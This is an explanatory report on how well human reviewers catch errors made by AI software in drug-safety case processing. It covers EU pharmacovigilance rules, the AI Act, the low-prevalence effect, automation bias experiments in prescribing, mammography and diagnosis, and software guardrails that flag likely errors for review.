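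The team reports that fewer than 10 per cent of outputs now need correction and is considering checking samples instead of every translation. If the figure comes from the translators' edits, it leaves out the errors they missed. The translators now correct each text before anyone relies on it. Under sampling, most texts would go through unread, and the checks would mainly serve to monitor the software. The translators might use the same screen and edit button as before, so somebody should tell them that their job has changed.

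### Binding rules and guidance

EU pharmacovigilance law holds companies responsible for results and lets them decide whether a person checks each label. Under Directive 2001/83/EC and the Commission's Implementing Regulation 520/2012, a company that sells a medicine must run a pharmacovigilance system and a quality system for it, employ enough trained staff, have a qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance, and report reactions by the legal deadlines. These duties are the same whether a person or a program chose the label. If the Lisbon report reaches the regulator 75 days late, the company has missed the deadline even if a reviewer approved the label.

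EMA explains how to meet these duties in its modules on good pharmacovigilance practice. According to its account of a meeting with industry, EMA planned to revise several modules in 2026, including those on quality systems and case reports, and to seek public comment on the case-report module.

The texts specifically about AI are less binding. EMA's *Reflection paper on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) covers the whole life of a medicine, and EMA's web page *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the medicinal product lifecycle* describes the paper as an outline of current thinking. LexBlog's *EMA adopts reflection paper on the use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) reports that EMA holds companies responsible for ensuring that their algorithms, models, datasets and data pipelines are fit for purpose, in pharmacovigilance as elsewhere. A company that buys its software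 therefore can't leave it to the vendor to ensure that the software is fit for purpose.

In January 2026 the EMA and the FDA jointly issued ten principles for using AI in drug development, which also cover the period after a medicine goes on sale. Law firm McGuireWoods, in *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development*, notes that they are not formal guidance for industry. EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) calls for oversight in proportion to the risk, a clear statement of the software's role and scope, and scheduled monitoring. The most useful principle for a review step is that companies should assess "the complete system including human-AI interactions". To do this, a company would have to measure both how often its software mislabels reports and how many wrong labels remain after the reviewers have finished. The FDA's draft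 guidance of January 2025 links the amount of checking to how much a decision relies on the model and how much harm a wrong decision could do.

The CIOMS report, published in December 2025, is not binding either. Experts from regulators, companies and research organisations wrote it, and Julie Durand of EMA stresses in *CIOMS Working Group XIV Upcoming report on AI in pharmacovigilance* (2025) that they alone are responsible for its views. It could still have considerable influence. In notes of a February meeting with industry, EMA (2026) calls it an important foundation for future regulatory guidance.

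EMA is preparing that guidance with its safety committee, PRAC, as a set of questions and answers on AI in pharmacovigilance. It launched a survey on the topics in May 2026 and expects to publish a draft for consultation in spring 2027, according to the June meeting notes from EMA (2026). Industry representatives asked for answers on human oversight and on what inspectors will expect. They may not get much detail, because regulators warned in February that many questions depend on context and that very detailed rules might not be feasible. The proposed EU Biotech Act would require EMA to issue AI guidance for several stages of a medicine's life, including after authorisation.

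### Whether the AI Act applies

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept a system's output instead of using one's own judgement), and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and to stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

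These abilities resemble the causal power and epistemic access that Sterz and colleagues require of an effective overseer. But Article 14 does not set a minimum detection rate, so reviewers could have all of these abilities and still miss most errors.

Most drug-safety software falls outside Article 14, which covers only high-risk systems. A system is high-risk mainly if it has a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment, education, credit assessment or law enforcement, or if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside assessment under certain EU product-safety laws, including those on medical devices. Annex III does not list sorting, translating, coding or summarising case reports, and EU medicines law is not one of those product-safety laws. Simmons & Simmons' *EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles for Good AI practice* (2026) likewise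 concludes that most uses of AI in a medicine's life cycle will not be subject to the high-risk requirements.

There are exceptions. Software that examines a patient's retina for damage from hydroxychloroquine, another of the CIOMS use cases, may well be a medical device. A hospital program that warns a doctor about two interacting drugs may well be one too. A drug-safety department could come under the employment heading if it used AI to evaluate its reviewers' performance. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* explains that, under the Commission's draft guidance, AI in a regulated product may be high-risk because of the ways it could realistically fail, whatever purpose the company states.

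An amending regulation, (EU) 2026/1744, delayed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 and, according to National Law Review, moved the date for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The delay makes little difference to the person who checks the Lisbon label, since her company's duties come mainly from pharmacovigilance law.

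### Rewriting the instruction

None of these texts gives a company the wording for its own procedure. For the seriousness label, "the reviewer verifies the AI output" could become:

> Check every report that the software has labelled non-serious. Compare the label with the reporter's original message and attachments, not with the extract or the summary. Look for a death, danger to life, a hospital stay, lasting disability or any other outcome on the seriousness list that the software has left out, misread or attached to the wrong person. Allow six minutes for a message of normal length, and take longer if you need it. Finish by the end of the working day after the message arrived. You may change the label without asking anyone. If the outcome is unclear, label the report serious and request a follow-up call. If you cannot open the original message, do not confirm the label; pass the report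 to the shift lead. Record the type of error you found, or that you found none. The head of case processing is responsible for the final label and for giving you enough time to check it.

The details of this rule are invented, and another company might reasonably choose different ones. For example, labelling unclear reports as serious will produce more needless upgrades. A written rule lets the company make that choice once instead of leaving it to each reviewer's temperament.

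Writing down the time per report lets the manager calculate how many reviewers she needs. Six minutes for each of the 70,600 reports in the non-serious pile comes to 7,060 hours, or between four and five full-time reviewers at 1,600 hours a year. If the company employs only two, they have about 2.7 minutes per report. The manager then has to make a conscious choice to hire more people, review fewer reports or accept a quicker check.

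In a CIOMS use case on data extraction, a company tested GPT-4 for filling in the fields of case reports, which experienced staff then checked. The estimated saving was 39 per cent, or about 20 minutes per case, which left roughly 31 minutes. The model extracted about 69 data points per case, of which 2.4 needed correction. If staff had spent the whole 31 minutes on checking, they would have had 27 seconds for each data point. The software also highlighted the extracted terms in the source document, which helps a reviewer confirm what the model found. But a hospital stay that the model missed would have no highlight, and a hurried reviewer might read only the highlighted parts. Some of the 20 minutes saved might be well spent on reading the rest. On its *Working Group XIV* page, CIOMS warns that automation aimed only at efficiency and financial targets could remove the value that people in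 the loop add.

The instruction makes the head of case processing answerable because she can change staffing and procedure. The reviewer still has to read the message and correct any errors she finds. But if emails become longer and six minutes is no longer enough, the reviewer can't fix that herself, and making her answer for every missed outcome would not give her more time.

System monitoring needs an instruction of its own:

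Each month, the monitoring lead draws a random sample from all incoming messages, including those that the intake software did not pass on as possible case reports. A reviewer compares each output with the original message, records whether it was right and, if not, the type of error, and corrects any errors. The monitoring lead compares the results with limits that the company set before it began using the software, and reports any breach to the software's owner within two working days. The owner is responsible for finding the cause and checking earlier reports that the same fault may have affected.

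The same person may follow both instructions on different days. On monitoring days she reads every report in the random sample, even if most are trivial, and records the correct outputs as well as the errors. She should not replace a dull report with one that looks more likely to contain an error, although that would often be sensible on a case-correction day.

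## Noticing rare errors

A reviewer who follows the rewritten instruction exactly can still overlook the Lisbon woman's hospital stay, and this may become more likely as the software improves. Suppose the reviewer checks 200 cases a day. If the software makes an error in 5 per cent of them, she encounters ten errors a day. If a better version makes an error in 0.1 per cent, she encounters one every five days, among about a thousand cases.

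The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. It also occurs when people search without software. A vigilance decrement is a decline in detection the longer someone keeps watch. If a reviewer notices fewer errors at 4 p.m. than at 9 a.m., in equally difficult cases with the same error rate, the likely cause is time on the task. Automation bias can occur only when a system gives an answer. For example, a reviewer might accept the software's "non-serious" rating for a case she would have called serious on her own.

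The terms overlap in practice. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) uses "vigilance decrement" to describe clinicians growing less watchful because an AI model rarely makes mistakes, which combines the effects of rare errors and of time. AHRQ lists automation bias separately and links it to time pressure and high workload.

Rarity itself seems to make targets easier to miss. In an experiment in *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people looked for two types of target, one defined by colour and the other by orientation. They missed more of whichever type was rarer, although the overall rate of targets stayed the same, so a general loss of vigilance could not explain the difference. Correcting thirty wrong codes a day may therefore not help a reviewer notice the one missing hospital stay.

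### What the search experiments found

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of other objects, a little like an X-ray of a suitcase. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of the pictures did.

Rich and colleagues (2008) used much simpler displays. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) report that people in that study looked for a horizontal line among vertical ones, or a letter T among Ls. The effect still appeared, so cluttered pictures are not its only cause. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites both teams' work among experiments in which untrained people sometimes missed 40 per cent or more of rare targets.

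Researchers disagree about why this happens. Kunar, Rich and Wolfe (2010), in *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence*, list three explanations from earlier work: people stop searching too soon, they demand stronger evidence before reporting a target, or they press the wrong button out of habit. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, favoured the habit explanation. People in their experiment responded too quickly when targets were rare, but often corrected their mistakes when allowed to change their last answer. But in later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, this option did not eliminate the effect. An option to change the last answer is easy to provide and worth having, but it can't help a reviewer who never saw the error.

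Wolfe and others also tried seven remedies, including having two people search together and forcing people to respond more slowly. According to *Individual differences*, only one increased detection of rare targets. It used short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback on their answers. It also increased false alarms, so some of the gain may have come from people being more willing to report a target rather than better at spotting one.

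Training and experience don't remove the problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of the effect in trained radiologists and US airport security officers. Those studies date from 2013, and much of the newer work uses volunteers. *Individual differences* cites miss rates of up to 30 per cent for radiologists and 95 per cent for baggage screeners. These figures alone don't show how much rarity contributed, because a well-hidden weapon is hard to find however often weapons appear.

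For errors as rare as 1 in 1,000, the closest figures come from a game in which players screen airport baggage. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92 per cent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. If a reviewer of 200 cases a day had the same detection rates, her work would look like this:

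| | Software wrong in 5% of cases | Software wrong in 0.1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors she meets per day | 10 | 0.2 |
| Share she notices | 92% | 27% |
| Errors she misses per day | 0.8 | 0.15 |
| Cases she reads for each error noticed | 22 | about 3,700 |

The better software still leaves fewer errors, even though she misses a much larger share of them. It would leave fewer even if she noticed none, since 0.2 is less than 0.8. So the low-prevalence effect is no reason to prefer worse software. But a company that measures a 92 per cent detection rate during a pilot and assumes the same rate after an upgrade would greatly overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch.

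Managers would not quickly see the problem in the reviewer's log. In O'Connell's *The Human Role In An AI-Dominated Pharma Landscape*, the consultant Brice Dreamer advises managers to investigate a correction rate that falls to zero, because it could mean better software or reviewers who have stopped checking. With the better software in the table, a reviewer who notices 27 per cent of errors has about a one-in-three chance of making no corrections in a month of 20 working days, and the log would also show none for a reviewer who clicks "verified" without reading.

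### How far reading a case resembles a search

Reviewing case reports is much like screening baggage. Most items contain nothing wrong, the reviewer must decide when she has looked long enough, and a miss can do far more harm than a false alarm. But the tasks also differ greatly. In *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes*, Paavola and Moore (2025) note that standard search studies use still displays, with about two seconds for each trial and targets defined by visual features. A case narrative takes minutes to read, and its errors depend on meaning. For example, the sentence "She recovered in hospital" looks the same whether or not the patient recovered.

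An omission doesn't appear in the narrative, so the task resembles a search only when the reviewer compares the summary with the email to look for outcomes missing from the summary.

Rarity may also affect judgement differently from search. Cox, a psychologist at Lehigh University, contrasts the low-prevalence effect with evidence that people broaden a category when examples of it become rarer. A reviewer who seldom sees a serious case that has been wrongly labelled might therefore upgrade more borderline cases needlessly, while perhaps still missing a hospital stay clearly mentioned at the end of a long email.

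The laboratory figures are therefore a poor basis for predicting a drug-safety reviewer's miss rate. The general finding probably carries over better, especially if lapses of attention cause many of the misses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 per cent of trials, and concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). Minds also wander during reading, so a reviewer can reach the end of an email without taking in the last lines.

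### Whether vigilance is a good safeguard

Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, argue that health care should not depend so heavily on clinicians' vigilance to keep AI safe. Even conscientious clinicians make mistakes and lose focus, so a safeguard that relies on their alertness will sometimes fail. They suggest ways to design systems so that human vigilance works better, and do not propose abandoning review. CIOMS cites the paper in its discussion of combating complacency, where its own examples include practice with simulated errors.

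*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an AI tool that flags a thyroid nodule as highly suspicious when the doctor thinks it is a harmless cyst. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she rejects it, she has to document and justify her decision, and she may be liable if the tool was right. Toro-Tobon objects that doctors who are already short of time must also detect and correct the errors of complex systems, which makes them the final guarantors of safety. Greater vigilance would help only with errors a doctor has not noticed, and this doctor has already noticed the possible error.

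One response is to give clinicians less to watch for. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarises proposals by the legal scholar Nicholson Price, who wants hospitals and regulators to define clear and limited oversight roles, with training and support. In the longer term, he wants them to evaluate AI systems as independent tools that can work without constant supervision. Such evaluations would at least show how often a system fails when nobody catches its mistakes. A drug company could test its seriousness labels this way before relying on any reviewer.

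There is also evidence that people and AI can work well together. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* cites a study in which pharmacists using a language model detected serious harm 1.5 times as well as pharmacists working alone. This is mainly evidence that software can help people find errors in prescriptions, not evidence of how well they would notice the software's own rare errors. The wider evidence is thin. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, describes pooled results for clinicians working with language models as highly imprecise, although some estimates favoured the combination.

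Adler-Milstein and her colleagues seem right about general instructions to be careful. Their argument is weaker when a reviewer has a specific comparison to make, enough time to make it and a manageable number of cases, though few reviewers may have all three.

### Time, workload and loss of skill

A reviewer who checks 200 cases in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each if she takes no breaks. Under the six-minute rule in the rewritten instruction, she could check 80. Errors would be just as rare at the slower pace, so the low-prevalence effect would remain. But she needs the extra time, because however alert she is, she cannot compare a long email with its summary in 2.4 minutes.

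A minimum time per case would do little to ensure careful review, because a reviewer can leave a case open while she answers messages. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* warns against judging a review's quality by its length, since a reviewer can spend a long time on a case and still rubber-stamp it, or review it well in a short time. Checking is also tiring. *Evaluating Fiscal Credibility Through the Lens of Durability* proposes that clinicians have a "finite verification budget" and that the fatigue of constant checking builds up. If that holds for drug safety, giving reviewers a new AI summary to check may make them check the seriousness label less carefully, even if the procedure for checking the label stays the same.

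Reviewers may also lose the skill they need for checking. The best-known evidence is a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), which Zhou (2025) reviews in detail in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Four centres in Poland introduced software that marks possible polyps during the examination. The researchers looked at colonoscopies done without the software and compared how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after.

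The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648 (a difference of 6 percentage points, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 28 years of experience on average. After adjustment for differences such as patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31 per cent lower. According to Rogelberg (2025), the researcher Marcin Romańczyk was surprised by the result and suspected that over-reliance on AI was part of the reason.

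The study was observational, however, and Zhou raises several objections. The patients before and after differed in sex and sedation rates, and may have differed in ways nobody recorded. Although the centres were in a randomised trial, it is unclear whether chance alone decided which later patients had an examination without AI. The researchers didn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which can strongly affect how many adenomas they find. They also had too few examinations to follow each doctor separately. The average number of advanced adenomas hardly changed, and doctors found cancer in six patients before and eight after.

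Even if the software caused the fall, the doctors may have searched less actively, having grown used to a system that marks polyps for them, rather than lost skill. It seems unlikely that they forgot within three months what they had practised for decades. Zhou cites another study in which doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when they used such software. HMP Global Learning Network quotes the researchers as concluding, cautiously, that continuous exposure "might reduce" detection, which suggests an effect on the doctors' behaviour.

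None of this shows that patients do worse when the software is on. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of examinations with AI and 36.7 per cent without. The concern is what happens when the software is off or wrong, and reviewers are there to catch its errors. Drug-safety reviewers who stop coding reports themselves could lose practice in the same way, though nobody seems to have measured this. CIOMS expects automation to reduce the size and experience of the workforce. New staff may then have to check work they have never learned to do.

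### Directing the reviewer's attention

If reviewers cannot give every word equal attention, software can point them to the words most likely to be wrong. Hakim, Painter and colleagues built three such checks for case reports in *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings* (2024). *Scientific Reports* published a version of the paper in 2025. The drug company GSK funded the work and employs many of the researchers.

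Their language model turned Japanese case reports into English narratives. Drug-safety experts examined 210 of the narratives and judged 35 per cent clinically accurate. About 60 per cent had the wrong drug name or other errors in the drug information. The model was small by 2026 standards, and a current one would probably do much better. Errors were so common that the study provides little evidence about how well people notice rare ones, but it shows which errors each check can detect.

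The first check looks for documents that probably aren't case reports. The program converts each incoming document into a list of numbers representing its content and measures the distance to the most similar reports in the training data. If the distance is large, it discards the document or flags it for a person. Hakim and colleagues tested this with 25 unsuitable documents, including 14 Wikipedia articles and 7 fake case reports. This distance score separated them from real reports with an AUROC of 0.80, which means that a randomly chosen unsuitable document scored as more unusual than a randomly chosen real report 80 per cent of the time. That seems too weak for automatic discarding, since a real report can be unusual because it describes a new kind of harm.

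The second check searches the Japanese and English texts for every drug in GSK's dictionary, treating brand and generic names as equivalent. If a drug appears in only one text, the program takes the case out of normal processing so that a person or another program can correct it. For example, if the Japanese original mentions amlodipine, a blood-pressure drug, but the English text has amiodarone, which treats irregular heartbeats, the check would find that neither name has a match. It can catch drugs that the translation left out as well as ones it invented.

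In 20 randomly chosen cases, this check caught every drug name that the model had invented, which is promising, but the sample is small. Even if each case had contained one invented name, 20 successes out of 20 would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 14 per cent. Some misspelled names got through, especially when the name was spelled correctly elsewhere in the text. A similar check of adverse event terms against MedDRA flagged many terms even in the human translations, perhaps because people describe symptoms in ordinary words. Reviewers who see that many false alarms may start to ignore the warnings.

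Another reason to catch invented names before a person reads the text, according to Hakim and colleagues, is that a reviewer might correct a false name and later remember it as true.

The third check measures the model's uncertainty about each word or part of a word it writes. Before choosing, the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. The check calculates the entropy of these probabilities:

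H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The entropy is about 0.06 (using natural logarithms) when two options have probabilities of 99 and 1 per cent, and 0.69 when each has a probability of 50 per cent. The program highlights the most uncertain 10 per cent of each text, with different shades for the top 5 and top 1 per cent. Because the thresholds are relative to each text, a flawless narrative gets about as much highlighting as a terrible one, so the reviewer can't judge a narrative's quality by the amount of highlighting.

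Average uncertainty was higher in the clinically accurate narratives than in the inaccurate ones, and Hakim and colleagues suggest that the model may have been more confident where it was more likely to be wrong. A company that sent reviewers the cases with the highest average uncertainty would have sent them many of the better translations. The highlighted words might still have been the right ones to check within each case, but the paper gives only one example of this and does not measure it. In the earlier invented example, 400 of the 600 wrong labels had low confidence scores. A company has to test whether its own software's errors also tend to have low scores before it uses the scores to choose cases for review.

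A confident omission can pass all three checks. Suppose the model processes the Lisbon email and leaves out "the hospital kept me for three nights". The email still looks like a case report, the drug names match, and the missing phrase probably doesn't match any dictionary term word for word. Entropy is calculated only for the words the model writes, so the omitted words get no score and no highlight. *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* cites rates of about 3.5 per cent for omissions and 1.5 per cent for invented content in nearly 13,000 sentences from AI-written clinical notes.

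Flags that work can counteract the low-prevalence effect by making errors more common among the cases a person reads. Suppose 20,000 cases contain 20 errors, and a flag selects 1,000 cases that include 12 of them. Errors make up 1.2 per cent of the flagged cases. At the detection rates from the baggage game, a reviewer would notice 11 of those 12 errors, but only about 5 of the 20 if she read all 20,000 cases without flags.

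The other 8 errors are now among 19,000 unflagged cases, a rate of less than one in 2,000. A reviewer who has learned to rely on the flags is unlikely to find them by reading the summaries more carefully. To find missing outcomes, she would do better to start with the patient's message, list every serious outcome it mentions, and only then check the software's summary for each one.

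## Judging independently or confirming the system's answer

A reviewer who lists the serious outcomes in the Lisbon email before she opens the software's summary can compare her own answer with the software's. If she first sees the label "non-serious" and a button to confirm it, she starts from the software's answer and may look only for reasons to agree.

Automation bias takes two forms. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not point it out. In a commission error, a person follows the system's wrong advice despite evidence against it. If duplicate-detection software fails to flag two reports about the same patient, the reviewer may make an omission error by counting both. If it wrongly pairs reports about two different patients, she may make a commission error by merging them. The two forms overlap when the system labels a report's seriousness. A reviewer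 who confirms "non-serious" for the Lisbon report has both missed the hospital stay and followed wrong advice.

### Relying too much or too little

It is often reasonable to follow a system that is usually right, especially if checking is slow and a mistake would do little harm. Relying on the system becomes automation bias when a person skips a check they could and should have made. We can tell the two apart only when the software is wrong and the email contains evidence of the error.

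The opposite fault is rejecting good advice, which Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, call disuse of automation. In a primary-care trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that a language model gave when it flagged a clinician's notes as incorrect or harmful. They rated 92 per cent of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5 per cent of cases and partly in another 57.3 per cent, and the experts considered 71.6 per cent of the clinicians' decisions unjustified. The review covered only flagged notes, so the figures probably overstate how often clinicians reject the model's advice in general.

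People may also accept advice selectively. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach describe earlier research in which participants were more likely to follow an algorithm's negative judgement if it concerned someone from a negatively stereotyped minority. A drug-safety reviewer who has long believed that a product is harmless might likewise accept the software's "unrelated" ratings too easily and question its "probable" ratings too much.

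### Experiments with wrong advice

In the experiment closest to drug safety, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 Australian medical students in their last two years to prescribe from a list of medicines for nine fictional patients. For each patient, one medicine on the list was clearly dangerous. The students worked with no alerts for three patients and with correct alerts for three. For the other three, the system did not flag the dangerous medicine and flagged a safe one instead. Lyell and colleagues told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and to always check them against a drug reference they could open from the same screen.

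| Alerts | Missed the dangerous prescription | Withheld a safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The comparison with no alerts makes this good evidence of automation bias. Students often missed dangerous prescriptions without help, but missed many more when a system was supposed to flag them. The 8.3 per cent in the second row measures the opposite error, in which students overrode a correct alert. Interruptions and longer case histories did not clearly affect automation bias.

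The same figures also show why using the alerts could still be sensible. If the system flags a share c of the dangerous prescriptions, and students behave as they did in the experiment, the percentage they miss is:

missed = 8.3 × c + 77.8 × (1 − c)

Students miss fewer errors with the system than the 49.1 per cent they miss without it once c, the share of errors the system flags, exceeds about 0.41. If the system flags 95 per cent of the errors, students would miss about 12 per cent. The alerts can therefore still be useful despite automation bias, although the calculation leaves out the safe medicines that students withhold after false alerts. But the bias makes students a poor safeguard against the alerts' failures, because they catch only 22 per cent of the errors that the system misses, when they would have caught 51 per cent without it.

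The participants were students and nobody could come to harm, but experienced professionals are also susceptible. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated them on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each one. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

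These differences are very large, but they combine the harm from wrong suggestions with any help from right ones. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated and was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. In a separate study from Milan, radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

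A study published in *Radiology* in July 2026 tested mammogram readers using a commercial AI tool and mistakes the tool had actually made. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, describes the participants as ten readers from the British breast-screening programme with a median of 14 years' experience. They read the mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that in the 14 cases where the tool missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it.

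In the healthy cases that the tool had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity (the share they correctly cleared) rose from 21 to 39 per cent when they had the tool, so false alarms did not mislead them in the same way. The readers may have become more reluctant to call women back when they had the tool, which would explain both this rise and the fall in sensitivity. Eye-tracking showed that they looked slightly less at the cancers the tool had missed, with 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. That difference seems too small to explain the fall in sensitivity, so they may have seen many of the same areas and judged them differently. The order of the two rounds was fixed, and there were only ten readers, so the exact figures are uncertain.

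Doctors who use language models seem to have a similar problem. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a randomised trial to measure it in *Trust or Verify?*, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports the results. The participants were 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

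Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent in the group with unaltered recommendations. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). About 70 per cent of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The scores cover all six patients, so if the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the difference on the other three was about twice the overall difference.

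People who agree with a system's wrong answer sometimes would have made the same mistake on their own, so not every such agreement is automation bias. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) could estimate how often this happens in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to all of them, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only some, chosen at random. When the assistant was wrong, doctors gave a matching diagnosis in 55.8 per cent of cases if they saw its suggestions and 38.8 per cent if they didn't.

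The difference of 17 points might be due to chance (odds ratio 2.08, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.89 to 5.19). If it is real, about two-thirds of the matching errors would have happened anyway. Overall, the assistant helped doctors, who included the correct diagnosis in their top three in 74.6 per cent of consultations with it and 62.3 per cent without it. The company that makes the assistant is among the study's affiliations, but the study's data and code are public.

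Specialists may be better at noticing hallucinations, or content that a model has invented. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (2026), general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5 per cent of a medical model's responses. The paper concludes that cardiologists usually identify them. But if the count depends on the cardiologists' reports, it leaves out any hallucination that they all believed.

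None of these experiments tested drug-safety assessors. They make it likely that assessors are susceptible too, but they don't provide a detection rate that a company could use for its own reviewers.

### When call workers disagreed with a faulty score

The most encouraging evidence comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether to investigate reports of possible abuse or neglect. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied 11,802 cases from before and after the county introduced a risk score in August 2016. For each child, the software uses county records to estimate the risk of removal from the home and of another call to the hotline. The worker sees the highest result as a score from 1 to 20. If any child's removal score is 18 or more, the case is labelled a "mandatory" investigation,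 and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case.

After the launch, the county discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the software had calculated some scores from incorrect information. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores workers saw with the scores the software should have shown. Most were equal or close, but some differed greatly.

The workers did use the score. They investigated about 45 per cent of cases both before and after its introduction, but their choices now agreed with it more closely. They were also less likely to follow it when it was wrong:

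- Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher, and about 30 per cent of the others.
- They investigated 66 per cent of all cases labelled mandatory, but 57 per cent of those that had the label by mistake.
- Among cases that should have had the mandatory label, they investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even if the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

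The later investigations suggest that the underestimated cases were more worrying. Among investigated cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers offered services in more than half of those that had been underestimated, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

The call workers had information that the score lacked. They had heard the caller's account, and they could look up the correct information in the county's records, because the fault affected the score's inputs but not the records. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all of this probably helped, and they ask whether workers hired later would do as well.

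The study cannot show which of these advantages mattered, since it did not vary them, or that workers noticed the errors. A worker who decides mainly from the call and the records will often disagree with a wrong score without realising it is wrong. That protects children just as well, but it is different from examining a score and finding it faulty. The study also measures correctness against the score the software should have given, which is itself only a prediction. Nobody knows what an investigation would have found in the cases that workers closed.

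Among cases that deserved the mandatory label, the share that workers investigated rose from 58 per cent before the software to 71 per cent afterwards. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the sudden increase to the software, but the share was just as high when the software displayed a low score, which is hard to explain. The cases affected by the fault may have differed in some other way, for example by involving more alarming calls. If so, that difference may explain part of what looks like successful correction.

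Even with these doubts, the study is a useful contrast to the mammography experiments. A radiologist and an AI tool look at the same image, whereas the call workers had information that the score lacked. De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that nobody expected the workers to follow the score every time, because risk was only one of the reasons to investigate. A drug-safety reviewer who has the original email is in a similar position to the call workers, but a reviewer who sees only the software's summary has less information than the software had.

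### When a second check adds protection

Suppose the software misses 30 per cent of the hospital stays in patients' emails, and a reviewer working alone also misses 30 per cent. The share that gets past both is:

missed by both = share the software misses × share of those that the reviewer also misses

If the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the software's, she misses 30 per cent of the stays that the software missed, so together they miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, or 9 per cent of all the stays. If she approves whatever the software passed, she misses every stay that it missed, and together they miss 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, or 30 per cent. Her check then adds nothing, although she would have found 70 per cent of the stays on her own.

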